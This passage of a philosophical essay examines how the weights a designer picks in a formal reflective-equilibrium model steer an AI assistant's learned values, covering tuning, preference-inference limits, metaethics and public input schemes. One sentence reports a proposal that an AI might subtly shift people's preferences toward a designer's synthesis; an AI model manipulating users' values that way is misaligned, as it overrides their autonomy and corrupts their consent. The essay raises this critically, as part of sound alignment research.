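The charge is stronger because some weights correspond to positions that moral philosophers dispute. Peter Singer distrusts the judgements from which reflective equilibrium starts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he draws on brain scans of people considering runaway trolleys. Areas linked to emotion are more active when people imagine pushing someone off a footbridge than when they imagine the original case, which involves no pushing. Singer thinks this is because humans evolved with violence at close quarters, whereas killing by trolley has been possible for only a century or two. He thinks that difference has no moral importance, and concludes that reflective equilibrium is wrong to give considered judgements a central role. A designer who agrees with him has a reason to give faithfulness a low weight, while one who agrees with Catherine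 Elgin that initial judgements deserve a presumption in their favour has a reason to raise it.

A person using wide reflective equilibrium can consider Singer's argument for herself. She might discard the judgements it discredits, or keep them for now and revise them using what she has learned about their origin. The formal model does not represent arguments about where a judgement came from, so the designer has to take a side before Maria's run begins. The published weight of 0.10 for faithfulness is closer to Singer's side than to Elgin's.

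The weight only partly matches Singer's view, because it applies to all of Maria's judgements and his argument applies only to those with a suspicious history. A filter that removed only those judgements would be closer. T. M. Scanlon would object to it, because he thinks reflective equilibrium doesn't allow any class of considered judgements to be excluded in advance.

The weight for systematicity corresponds to a different dispute, over whether good moral judgement depends on having principles. Jonathan Dancy defends moral particularism, the view that it does not. He argues that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing in another. Someone who has borrowed a book normally has a reason to return it to the lender, but perhaps not if the lender stole it from a library. A designer who agreed with Dancy would give systematicity almost no weight, while a utilitarian,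 who expects one principle to cover everything, would give it a lot.

Even a weight of zero would not fully satisfy a particularist, because the model also penalises judgements that no principle explains. Suppose Maria keeps her five judgements and adopts no principles at all. At the published weights, her score is:

account = 1 − (5/7)² ≈ 0.490

systematicity = 0

faithfulness = 1

Z = 0.35 × 0.490 + 0.55 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.27

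If she lists the same five judgements as five principles, she scores about 0.82. The assistant would treat all five cases the same either way, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption that moral views should have principles behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions that assumption because the method lets people revise the content of every principle but not the requirement to have principles. It notes that Rawls once defined reflective equilibrium without mentioning principles, in the index to a later book.

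Maria's example is symmetrical, so {s1} does exactly as well as {s2} at any weights. A designer who believes in welfare therefore could not make the welfare principle win by changing the weights. She would have to change the sentence pool, filter out a judgement or choose a suitable tie-break. In this example, the weights settle only how many principles Maria has and how much she revises.

The division is less clear when the moral views differ in structure. If concern for welfare fits into one principle while respect for choices needs three separate rules, a high weight for systematicity favours welfare. A designer could therefore promote her own view indirectly through the weights, which gives critics a reason to examine them. This does not show that any particular designer chose the weights for that purpose.

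### Tuning the settings until the answers look right

Slant becomes much more likely when the designer can see the results before finalising the settings. Suppose she is certain that an assistant should refuse a ruinous bet. She runs the program at the published weights, and the random draw leads to {s1}, so the assistant places the bet. She takes this for a fault, and a weight of 0.55 for systematicity now seems high to her, so she tries (0.55, 0.20, 0.25). The draw leads to {s1, s7}, and the assistant still places the bet. She then tries (0.60, 0.02, 0.38). Maria now keeps all five judgements and the assistant refuses, so the designer stops there.

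The designer never entered an opinion about betting, and she can defend each change as correcting an excessive preference for simplicity. But if the first draw had led to {s2}, the assistant would have refused the bet straight away and she would have kept the published weights. Maria would then have lost her judgements about the climb and the diary. The designer's view of the bet determined when the search ended, and therefore how many principles Maria has.

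Beisbart and colleagues describe ways to set the weights, one of which is likewise to look for plausible results. They add that the case for the method would be strong if some set of weights gave it many desirable features while avoiding the objections to it. This is itself a kind of reflective equilibrium, in which the designer adjusts general settings to fit her judgements about particular results. It is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but in a value learner the designer would be testing the settings against her own judgements, when the program is supposed to systematise Maria's.

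Beisbart and colleagues' choice of weights is a poor example of moral slant, because they worked with seven symbols with no assigned meaning and could not have known whether a result favoured welfare or choice. The expectations they checked were about form, for example that a contradiction would disappear and that a symmetrical starting point would produce two equally good results. Those expectations may still favour people who like systematic theories, but they cannot favour a verdict about betting. A company testing a real assistant would not have this protection, because it would read the answers in plain language.

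Tuning can also be unintentional. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) mentions that programmers may build assumptions into a preference-learning system just by correcting its "obvious mistakes". Which mistakes look obvious depends on the programmer.

### What behaviour and simplicity leave open

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone does not reveal a person's preferences, which seems to strengthen the charge further. The paper represents a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores what she could do in each situation by how much she wants it. The planner turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

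When Maria drove her neighbour to hospital, any of these could have been true:

- She wanted to help him and acted fairly rationally.
- She wanted nothing, and her planner would have produced the same behaviour whatever she wanted.
- She wanted him to suffer, and she always picks the action that serves her wishes worst.

Watching a person for longer does not settle what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, and prove that any reward function fits this knowledge if paired with a suitable planner. If an AI acts on a guess, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

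The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they show that preferring shorter programs does not solve the problem, whichever reasonable programming language is used. A program that already describes Maria's behaviour needs only a few more instructions to add that she wants nothing, so this explanation is about as short as any can be. A sensible explanation can also be reversed by adding little more than two minus signs, one to the reward function and one to the planner.

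They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe every human bias exactly. In one experiment, the amount people would pay for goods changed with irrelevant digits from their social security numbers. A full explanation would have to state how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. One critic replied that human behaviour is so complex that the sensible explanation might still be the shortest way to produce it. Armstrong answered that, even then, simplicity could not distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite.

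The observer therefore has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these. More recent work makes such assumptions explicit. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning how to get what they want. It assumes these people improve in a particular pattern over time, then proves either that a method for inferring their preferences has a guarantee or that no guarantee is possible. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an observer can identify a person's rewards exactly if it already knows a way of acting whose expected reward is zero in every situation.

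For reflective equilibrium, the result matters most before the run begins, because the method starts from judgements that Maria states, and speech is also behaviour. Armstrong notes in his 2020 post that an algorithm could treat everything people say and write as moves by rational agents to get what they want, much as a listener discounts a dishonest politician's speech. Taking Maria at her word is therefore a normative assumption. But almost everyone, including Maria, makes the same assumption about other people, so it is hardly a value particular to the designer.

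The theorem does not cover what happens once Maria's judgements are in the program. The closest parallel to it there is a run in which faithfulness has no weight, so that all theories with a single principle tie for first place. Any positive weight for faithfulness breaks that tie in favour of theories closer to what Maria said, so it acts as a normative assumption. The evidence that her judgements leave open how large the weight should be comes from the worked example, not the theorem.

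The theorem also doesn't show that the assumptions have to be moral or unique to the designer. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want and when others act irrationally, so they must already share many assumptions. They list reflective equilibrium among the proposals for finding a person's real preferences that remain "underdefined and disputed". The later formal model removed much of the vagueness, but only because somebody chose its numbers.

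Armstrong and Mindermann's strongest support for the charge is a survey of how people's judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Within one culture, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions also affects how people judge their own values. They conclude that any division of behaviour into wants and mistakes contains information about whoever made it, including their culture. A designer who removes Maria's judgement about the bet because gambling upsets her makes such a division. A designer from another culture might have counted her distress as part of what she values.

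The more assumptions the machine needs, the more the designer's values can shape the result. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough for an algorithm to make sense of everything people have written about them. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences overlap so much in the brain that each correction helps only with similar cases. Programmers would then have to keep correcting the algorithm, adding more of their own judgement each time.

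### Whether the settings concern only good reasoning

A defender of the method could reply that the weights are epistemic, meaning they concern good reasoning rather than right and wrong. Scientists also trade simplicity against fit with the data. Beisbart and colleagues note that philosophers of science have recognised such conflicts since at least Thomas Kuhn's work in 1977. Few people would say that an astronomer who prefers a simple theory of planetary motion is relying on a hidden moral view.

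A long debate in the philosophy of science gives reason to doubt this reply. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and what counts as enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk.

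The weights involve a similar risk. If faithfulness counts for too much, Maria may keep a prejudice that reflection should have removed. Richard Brandt and R. M. Hare both suspected that considered judgements often rest on prejudice. She may also lose something she really values because it fits badly with the rest, if systematicity is weighted too heavily. A designer has to decide which mistake is worse, which is partly a moral question for an assistant that handles people's diaries and money.

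Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and let others decide what to do. The program could likewise report the score of every state and leave the choice to someone else, but those scores already include the weights. Heather Douglas has made a similar point about science since 2000. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, experts who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A rule for borderline slides produces either more false alarms or more missed cancers, so choosing the rule requires a value judgement before anyone calculates a probability. A value learner's designer faces borderline cases just as early, for example when deciding whether the welfare principle implies giving a frail patient a true test result.

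Douglas accepts values that help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but rejects values used at that stage as a reason to believe the conclusion. This distinction helps assess the charge against the designer. A designer who raises the weight of faithfulness because she thinks losing a real value is worse than keeping a prejudice has let a moral view influence the result, whereas one who raises it because the assistant then refuses the bet has slanted the result.

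### Adequate, unavoidable or arbitrary

Another defence is that every method has settings that someone must choose. Armstrong's weighted sum needs a common scale, a majority vote needs a list of voters, and a person who reflects alone still trades simplicity against her convictions. Influence alone is therefore a weak complaint, since no alternative would remove it. But a designer can still be at fault for how they use that influence, just as a party is at fault if it draws constituency boundaries to win, even though every election needs boundaries. Private reflection also differs in that Maria's trade-offs affect her own values, while a designer's affect other people's, which raises the question of whether the designer has a mandate to make them.

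Armstrong hopes that any reasonable settings would give a result the person finds acceptable, partly because a synthesis includes strong general preferences, such as not wanting everyone dead, which steer it away from disasters. He also expects a future AI to have such large resources that satisfying a minor preference will usually take only a small share of them. If he is right, the designer's choice of settings matters much less.

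Armstrong's reasons depend on features that the formal model lacks. A weighted sum counts every preference, but the model can reverse Maria's judgement about the bet, and her original judgement then has no further effect on what the assistant does. The model also weights all her judgements equally, so her deepest convictions get no special protection. A designer who relies on adequacy would therefore have to test for it, which requires a standard of what is acceptable. Armstrong admits that a complete definition of a terrible outcome could itself serve as the utility function he is trying to construct. Even a successful test would not settle who may choose among the adequate results.

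It also matters what the designer knew. If she picked 0.55 without any idea that it would affect bets or diaries, the choice seems arbitrary rather than partisan. This is a good reply to the accusation of deliberate slant, and it fits the published weights well. But it no longer applies after the first test, because if she has seen the results and keeps the setting, she has chosen it knowingly. She could also slant the results without meaning to. A designer trained in philosophy may find it natural for moral views to have few principles, and so give systematicity a high weight without considering any particular result. And people who have to live with the assistant may not be reassured that its settings are arbitrary.

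### How the verdict depends on metaethics

The designer can have distorted Maria's values only if there was something to distort. Some defenders of reflective equilibrium are moral realists and regard the method as a source of evidence about moral truths. A realist could in principle calibrate the program by collecting cases in which the right answer is known, running the program on them at many settings, and keeping the settings that recover those answers for new cases. A setting that failed the test would be inaccurate, whatever the designer's motives.

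In practice, calibration involves the same steps as tuning. The designer who kept changing the weights until the assistant refused the bet could say that she was calibrating it against a known moral truth. The only difference is whether her reference case is true, and people who disagree about ethics will disagree about that. She could use only cases that nearly everyone accepts, such as the wrongness of cruelty, but many settings would probably pass such an easy test.

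A constructivist, who thinks that the procedure helps to make the values what they are, cannot calibrate it even in principle. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, explains the difference with a watch. People keep their watch's battery charged because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and they would not have this reason to charge the battery. A constructivist who wants to replace Maria's five judgements with a tidier set therefore needs another reason to prefer it. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a later paper in the same dispute, observes that philosophers who base moral facts on people's responses rarely count all actual responses and instead privilege some. Every designer who sets a filter or a weight also privileges some responses.

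One constructivist reply is that some conditions may be better than others for judging values, just as it may make sense to judge colours in daylight and not in a dark room, even if colours depend on how things look to people. The comparison is fair for conditions such as being calm and well informed, which most people accept. It offers little help with the weights, because people share no comparable standard for how many judgements to give up for a simpler theory.

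The constructivist could also appeal to Maria's own view of how she should reflect. *On the limits of idealized values* examines the theory that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. It concludes that, without some strong empirical assumptions, this theory does not provide the privileged and authoritative standard that some people hope for, partly because it tends to be circular or indeterminate. Maria's case has both problems. If she has to reflect to find out how she wants to reflect, the program already needs settings for that earlier round, and different settings might give different answers.

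| | If moral truths exist independently of the procedure | If the procedure helps to make the values |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | The settings can make the result more or less accurate. | The designer is partly an author of the values. |
| Slant | It is a distortion if it leads away from the truth. | It shows up only by comparison with other designers' results or with what Maria accepts. |
| No mandate | An accurate setting is still accurate, though using it may be wrong. | Consent and disclosure become central, because no setting can claim accuracy. |

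The charge of slant still makes sense under constructivism. The experiment with twenty designers would work just as well if there were no moral truths, because it compares the designers' results with their beliefs rather than with the right answer. But a constructivist cannot defend a setting by arguing that it gets morality right, so the defence has to rest more on the designer's mandate.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. Such an agreement could provide a mandate. Applied to reflective equilibrium, it would allow a weight to be legitimate without being uniquely correct, much as a speed limit can be. But somebody must first decide who has a relevant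 stake. If the climber P and the carer Q both do, they would have to agree on settings that neither has thought about, and each would have reason to ask which of them the settings favour.

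## Ways to limit the designer's influence

A designer who accepts that her settings shape Maria's values can try to limit her influence. She can let Maria's own views about method change the procedure, test many settings instead of defending one, publish the settings with the result, or ask the public to choose them.

### Letting people's views about method change the procedure

People may have opinions about how a machine should combine their values. Someone might want a simple moral system, or distrust what they think when they are upset. Armstrong's 2019 research agenda uses these opinions, called meta-preferences, to take decisions away from the designer. His system starts with a fixed default method for combining values and lets weighted meta-preferences modify it.

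Most meta-preferences endorse or reject other preferences. If Maria wishes that gambling upset her less, the system gives less weight to her judgement about gambling. The stronger her wish, the larger the reduction, so a vague wish to follow some formal standard need not override her love for a particular person.

Other meta-preferences are about the synthesis itself. For example, a philosopher might want simple preferences to count for more. The system combines these meta-preferences by the default method and uses the result to change how it combines everything else. Each meta-preference may refer only to preferences at lower levels, so the system can work from the top level down without circularity. Armstrong also lets these meta-preferences change the process but not fix the form of the result, so the philosopher can ask for simple preferences to get extra weight but not for the final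 values to be simple.

Armstrong compares the default to a racing car design that starts with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor and leaves the rest to an AI. But no higher level can change how the system combines the wishes at the top level, so the default always decides how they are combined. He admits that some of his starting choices are "somewhat arbitrary", including how much weight a meta-preference needs before it seriously changes the method.

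In the formal model, the designer chooses how far a wish of a given strength shifts the weights. Suppose the weights start at (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) and Maria has a fairly strong wish to keep her judgements. If that wish moves 0.01 from systematicity to faithfulness, Maria still ends up with one principle, but if it moves 0.02, she ends up with two.

A person's meta-preferences include her wishes about how her preferences should be combined. Armstrong advises designers either to let these wishes change the design automatically or to be aware that they are overriding her. Many people have no such wishes, and he thinks overriding may be inevitable because most people have never thought deeply about how to combine preferences.

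The designer also has to find out what the meta-preferences are. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that one could ask a person about infinitely many comparisons, so choosing which to ask about already requires a theory of what values are. They also argue that using meta-preferences to correct ordinary preferences depends on value judgements from outside the preferences themselves.

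### Settings that endorse themselves

Armstrong keeps the default fixed partly because the wish for a simple moral system is itself simple, and so could otherwise keep reinforcing itself. A wish for complex values could undermine itself, because it is also simple and a procedure that favoured complexity would then give that wish less weight.

The formal model shows how two opposite settings can each endorse themselves. Suppose the designer runs it on Maria's views about method, with a new pool of five sentences:

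- **m1:** A moral view should rest on as few principles as possible.
- **m2:** It is right to merge two principles that always agree.
- **m3:** It is right to drop a principle that the others make redundant.
- **m4:** It is right to replace several rules with one that covers the same cases.
- **m5:** It is right to keep a separate principle for a single firm judgement.

m1 implies m2, m3 and m4, and it rules out m5. Maria accepts m2 to m5 and has no view on m1. She can adopt m1 as her only principle and reverse her view of m5, or she can keep her four judgements as four principles and reject m1. In both cases her commitments match her theory, so the scores differ only in systematicity and faithfulness.

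| Weights | Adopt m1 | Keep all four judgements | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.35, 0.55, 0.10) | 0.996 | 0.802 | adopt m1 |
| (0.55, 0.20, 0.25) | 0.990 | 0.928 | adopt m1 |
| (0.60, 0.02, 0.38) | 0.985 | 0.993 | keep all four |

If the designer let Maria's views about method reset the weights, the result would depend on their starting values. The program concludes that Maria wants few principles if systematicity has a high weight, and that she rejects that aim if the weight is very low. Either conclusion supports the weight that produced it. The middle weight leads her to adopt m1, which is a reason to raise the weight.

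Maria could break the deadlock with a view about how to weigh her views about method. But the program would need weights to combine that view with her others, and using those weights could also produce a result that favours them. The regress has no natural end, so somebody has to stop it, as Armstrong does with his default. He would let meta-preferences determine more of the method if someone found a version that always produces an answer and never strengthens a preference through feedback.

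### Whose views about method to trust

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, raised a different objection in the comments on Armstrong's work: many people seem to have terrible meta-preferences, so a system that follows those meta-preferences could end up with terrible values. For instance, someone might want never to reconsider what their religion or party taught them. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* similarly argues that what people say about such matters would often be disastrous if a machine carried it out.

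Dai is unsure whether moral realism is true. If it is, people whose meta-preferences lead them to different values can't all be right, and Armstrong's scheme might use only a small part of the world's resources according to the true moral theory. Dai would worry less if the scheme followed a careful philosopher such as William MacAskill. But MacAskill works out his values by doing philosophy, so the AI would have to learn to do philosophy too. Dai concludes that avoiding a terrible outcome may require "metaphilosophical paternalism", or overriding people's own ideas about how to settle philosophical questions.

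Armstrong replied that he would give more weight to people's ordinary preferences where their meta-preferences are bad. He expects a careful philosopher to find the synthesis understandable but rather untidy, and he accepts this because he wants an adequate result. He is even willing to build in some realist assumptions, since he thinks they would only move the result from one adequate outcome to another.

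Dai's objection is strong, because nothing guarantees that people are wiser about method than about anything else. But both remedies bring back the designer's influence, because someone has to decide which philosophy is good enough to impose, under Dai's remedy, or whose meta-preferences are bad, under Armstrong's. Dai sees a small hope that philosophers will find a method that most of them recognise as right, as happened in mathematics and science. Until then, a designer who overrides Maria's views about method can only replace them with the designer's own.

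Maria's approval of the finished synthesis would be some evidence that the designer had not overridden anything important. Armstrong expects people to resist any values a machine assigns them, so he suggests involving them in constructing the synthesis. He adds that if the designers were confident the synthesis was safe, they might want the AI to subtly shift people's preferences towards it. Approval obtained that way would not be evidence that the settings suited her.

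### Testing many settings

A designer who can't justify one set of weights can run the program with many and see whether the result changes. She doesn't have to test every set, because Beisbart and colleagues proved that if several sets of weights have the same global optima, any mixture of them has those optima too.

The proof relies on the achievement function being a weighted sum. If the designer averages two sets of weights, every state's new score is the average of its two old scores. A state that scores highest under both sets therefore also has the highest average, and any state that scores lower than it under both has a lower average.

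| Weights | {s1} | {s1, s7} |
|---|---|---|
| (0.35, 0.55, 0.10) | 0.9918 | 0.9867 |
| (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) | 0.9918 | 0.9908 |
| (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), halfway between them | 0.9918 | 0.9888 |
| (0.55, 0.20, 0.25) | 0.9796 | 0.9908 |

The weights in the first two rows give the same optima, {s1} and {s2}, so the designer knows that all weights on the line between those two points do too. If she also tests (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), which gives the same optima, she knows this for the whole triangle with those three points as corners.

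Maria has two principles in the last row, but a much smaller change in the weights is enough to give her the second. Starting from (0.55, 0.35, 0.10), the designer reaches a tie by moving 0.0125 from systematicity to faithfulness, and any further move adds the second principle. The published weights are just as close to a point where the result changes. If the designer starts there and moves slightly more than 0.0125 from account to faithfulness, Maria keeps a judgement that her single principle doesn't explain. Beisbart and colleagues are right that their weights lie in a larger region with the same results, but that region extends mainly towards less faithfulness.

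A test like this shows the designer how fragile a result is, but she still has to choose the range of weights to test. A single principle fits all of Maria's commitments only when faithfulness weighs less than 1/7 (about 0.14). A designer who thinks any respectful system would give faithfulness a weight of at least 0.15 would never see that result. The table shows how often each result comes up if she spreads her tests evenly over different ranges.

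| Range tested | One principle | Two principles | Five principles | Theory and commitments don't match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All possible weights | 14% | 25% | 3% | 58% |
| Faithfulness fixed at 0.10 | 33% | 33% | 1% | 33% |
| Faithfulness fixed at 0.25 | 0% | 48% | 2% | 50% |

The designer can't settle the matter by choosing the result that comes up most often, because how often each result comes up depends on the range of weights. Even if she includes all possible weights, she assumes that every part of the range deserves equal attention, including weights that nobody would defend.

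The theorem also covers only the weights, so the designer has to test the square in the formulas, the penalty of 0.3, the filter on judgements and the stopping rule separately. Ten such choices with three options each would give 59,049 combinations. She can't list all the options for the sentence pool, since there is always another sentence she could have included.

Testing is more useful for a modest aim, such as Armstrong's requirement that no reasonable variation lead to disaster. He suggests first running a synthesis in complicated toy environments, and possibly checking the finished values against a short list of criteria. Such a check makes sense when avoiding mistakes matters more than achieving perfection. The designers choose the criteria, but people with different moral views could probably agree on a list of disasters more easily than on a set of weights.

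### Reporting the settings with the result

Freivogel proposes that researchers report every equilibrium relative to the arguments, initial commitments and weights that produced it. The designer would report that with these seven sentences, these links, these five judgements and the weights (0.35, 0.55, 0.10), the program found two equally good results and picked one at random. This report would replace the claim that Maria values choice above welfare.

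This would let P and Q see what the designer had assumed, and let another team rerun the program with different assumptions. A complete report would need more than Freivogel's three items, though, because he held the formulas and penalties fixed in his simulations, and some of those also change the result in Maria's case. Few users would read such a report or know what a weight of 0.55 means for them, so the designer would do better to tell them which judgements would change if the settings were slightly different.

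But an assistant can't act on a conditional report. If a user asks it to place a bet, it has to use the results from some setting. A cautious designer could let it act only on judgements that every result supports at every tested setting, much as it could act only on what tied results share. The table shows what remains of Maria's five judgements as she adds settings to the test.

| Settings tested | Judgements that every result supports |
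|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.02, 0.38) | all five |
| the same, plus (0.55, 0.20, 0.25) | diary, test result, reminder |
| the same, plus (0.35, 0.55, 0.10) | test result |
| the same, plus (0.40, 0.60, 0) | none |

The last setting gives faithfulness no weight, so some of its optima contradict even her judgement about the test result. Most designers would exclude such a setting as absurd, which seems sensible, but by doing so they decide how much the assistant may do. More thorough testing leaves the assistant less to act on, unless the designer also decides which tests to ignore.

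The remedy works better for one person than for a population. In Freivogel's simulations, the pooled results from all starting positions included both sides of every question, so nothing would survive. The results from a single starting position almost never did. Both findings held at all five weight settings he tried, but he treated each setting separately. Less would survive if he combined them as the table does.

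The designer could relax the rule and let the assistant act on whatever most settings support. But what most settings support again depends on the range she tests.

### Letting the public choose the settings

If no setting is neutral, the people affected by the assistant could choose one. In a 2020 paper on AI and alignment, the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that designers need fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, and don't need to identify the true moral theory. He discussed three ways to find such principles, and a designer could try using each of them to choose the settings.

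One way to limit the designer's influence is to look for what different moral outlooks already share, such as support for human rights. Almost everyone would probably agree that Maria's judgements should count for something, which rules out a faithfulness weight of zero. Such agreement probably doesn't go much further, since most people have no view on how to trade off simplicity against faithfulness.

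Another way is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. For example, if the program merges the judgements of P and Q, the person choosing the weights would not know whether they are P or Q.

| Weights | Judgements lost by the person who loses out | Expected loss behind the veil |
|---|---|---|
| (0.35, 0.55, 0.10) | 2 | 1 |
| (0.55, 0.20, 0.25) | 1 | 0.5 |
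| (0.60, 0.02, 0.38) | 0 | 0 |

Someone who cared only about keeping their own judgements would choose the last row, but someone who also wanted guidance on new cases might accept a loss in return for a broad principle. Behind the veil, people can't favour themselves, but they would still have to decide how much that guidance is worth, which the weights were supposed to settle.

Gabriel's remaining option is to combine people's actual views through a method such as voting. Companies have begun to collect public views on how AI should behave, but they can still make many of the decisions themselves, as a recent OpenAI project shows. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Each read 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four possible answers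 to each prompt and explained the ranking.

A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that people's responses suggested, postponed some and rejected others. The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with how one model applied the Model Spec. That model had already been trained on data about human preferences, and another model might apply the same rules differently.

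The participants supplied judgements, but the company chose the procedure and so made a version of each of the four choices that reflective equilibrium requires.

| Choice | How OpenAI made it |
|---|---|
| Inputs | It chose the prompts, generated the answers and recruited only people who could read English. |
| Weights | Participants judged each case without trading principles off against each other. Internal reviewers then weighed their views against safety policy, product plans and practical limits. |
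| Stopping | It did not go back to the participants to check the final proposals. |
| Ties | It concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. |

OpenAI acknowledges most of these limits and released the data for others to analyse. It also describes a conflict between scale and legitimacy. A researcher who read the participants' answers noticed that they would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read everything as the number of participants grows, and people may find it harder to understand and accept a process with many automated parts. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in public input of this kind.

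Designers can give the public a larger role. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for collecting public views on Polis, an online platform where participants vote on each other's statements. The researchers turned the results into a constitution and trained a language model to follow it. In the formal model's terms, members of the public wrote part of the sentence pool. The researchers still had to decide which population to ask and how to turn votes into principles.

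Those are versions of Baum's decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation, and they come up again when people vote on the settings. Suppose three people choose the weights for Maria's assistant. Two want (0.35, 0.55, 0.10), which gives her one principle, and the third wants (0.60, 0.02, 0.38), which gives her five. A majority vote gives her one principle. Averaging the weights gives about (0.43, 0.37, 0.19) and two principles, which none of the three voted for. Whoever chooses between voting and averaging therefore determines how many principles Maria has. The three could vote on which method to use, but that vote would also need a rule.

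This regress is less damaging than the one about meta-preferences, because people can accept a rule as fair without proving that it is the best one. Existing legislatures have an advantage here because their members and voting rules are in place before any question about an assistant comes up, so nobody chose those rules to favour P or Q. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article, argues that legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should decide whether AI identifies bombing targets, and that the answer should not depend on the courage of one company's chief executive. But a legislature answers only to one country's voters, while a company may offer the same assistant in many countries. Even a legislature willing to decide the bombing question is unlikely to vote on whether a penalty in a formula should be squared, so the designer will probably still make that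 choice.
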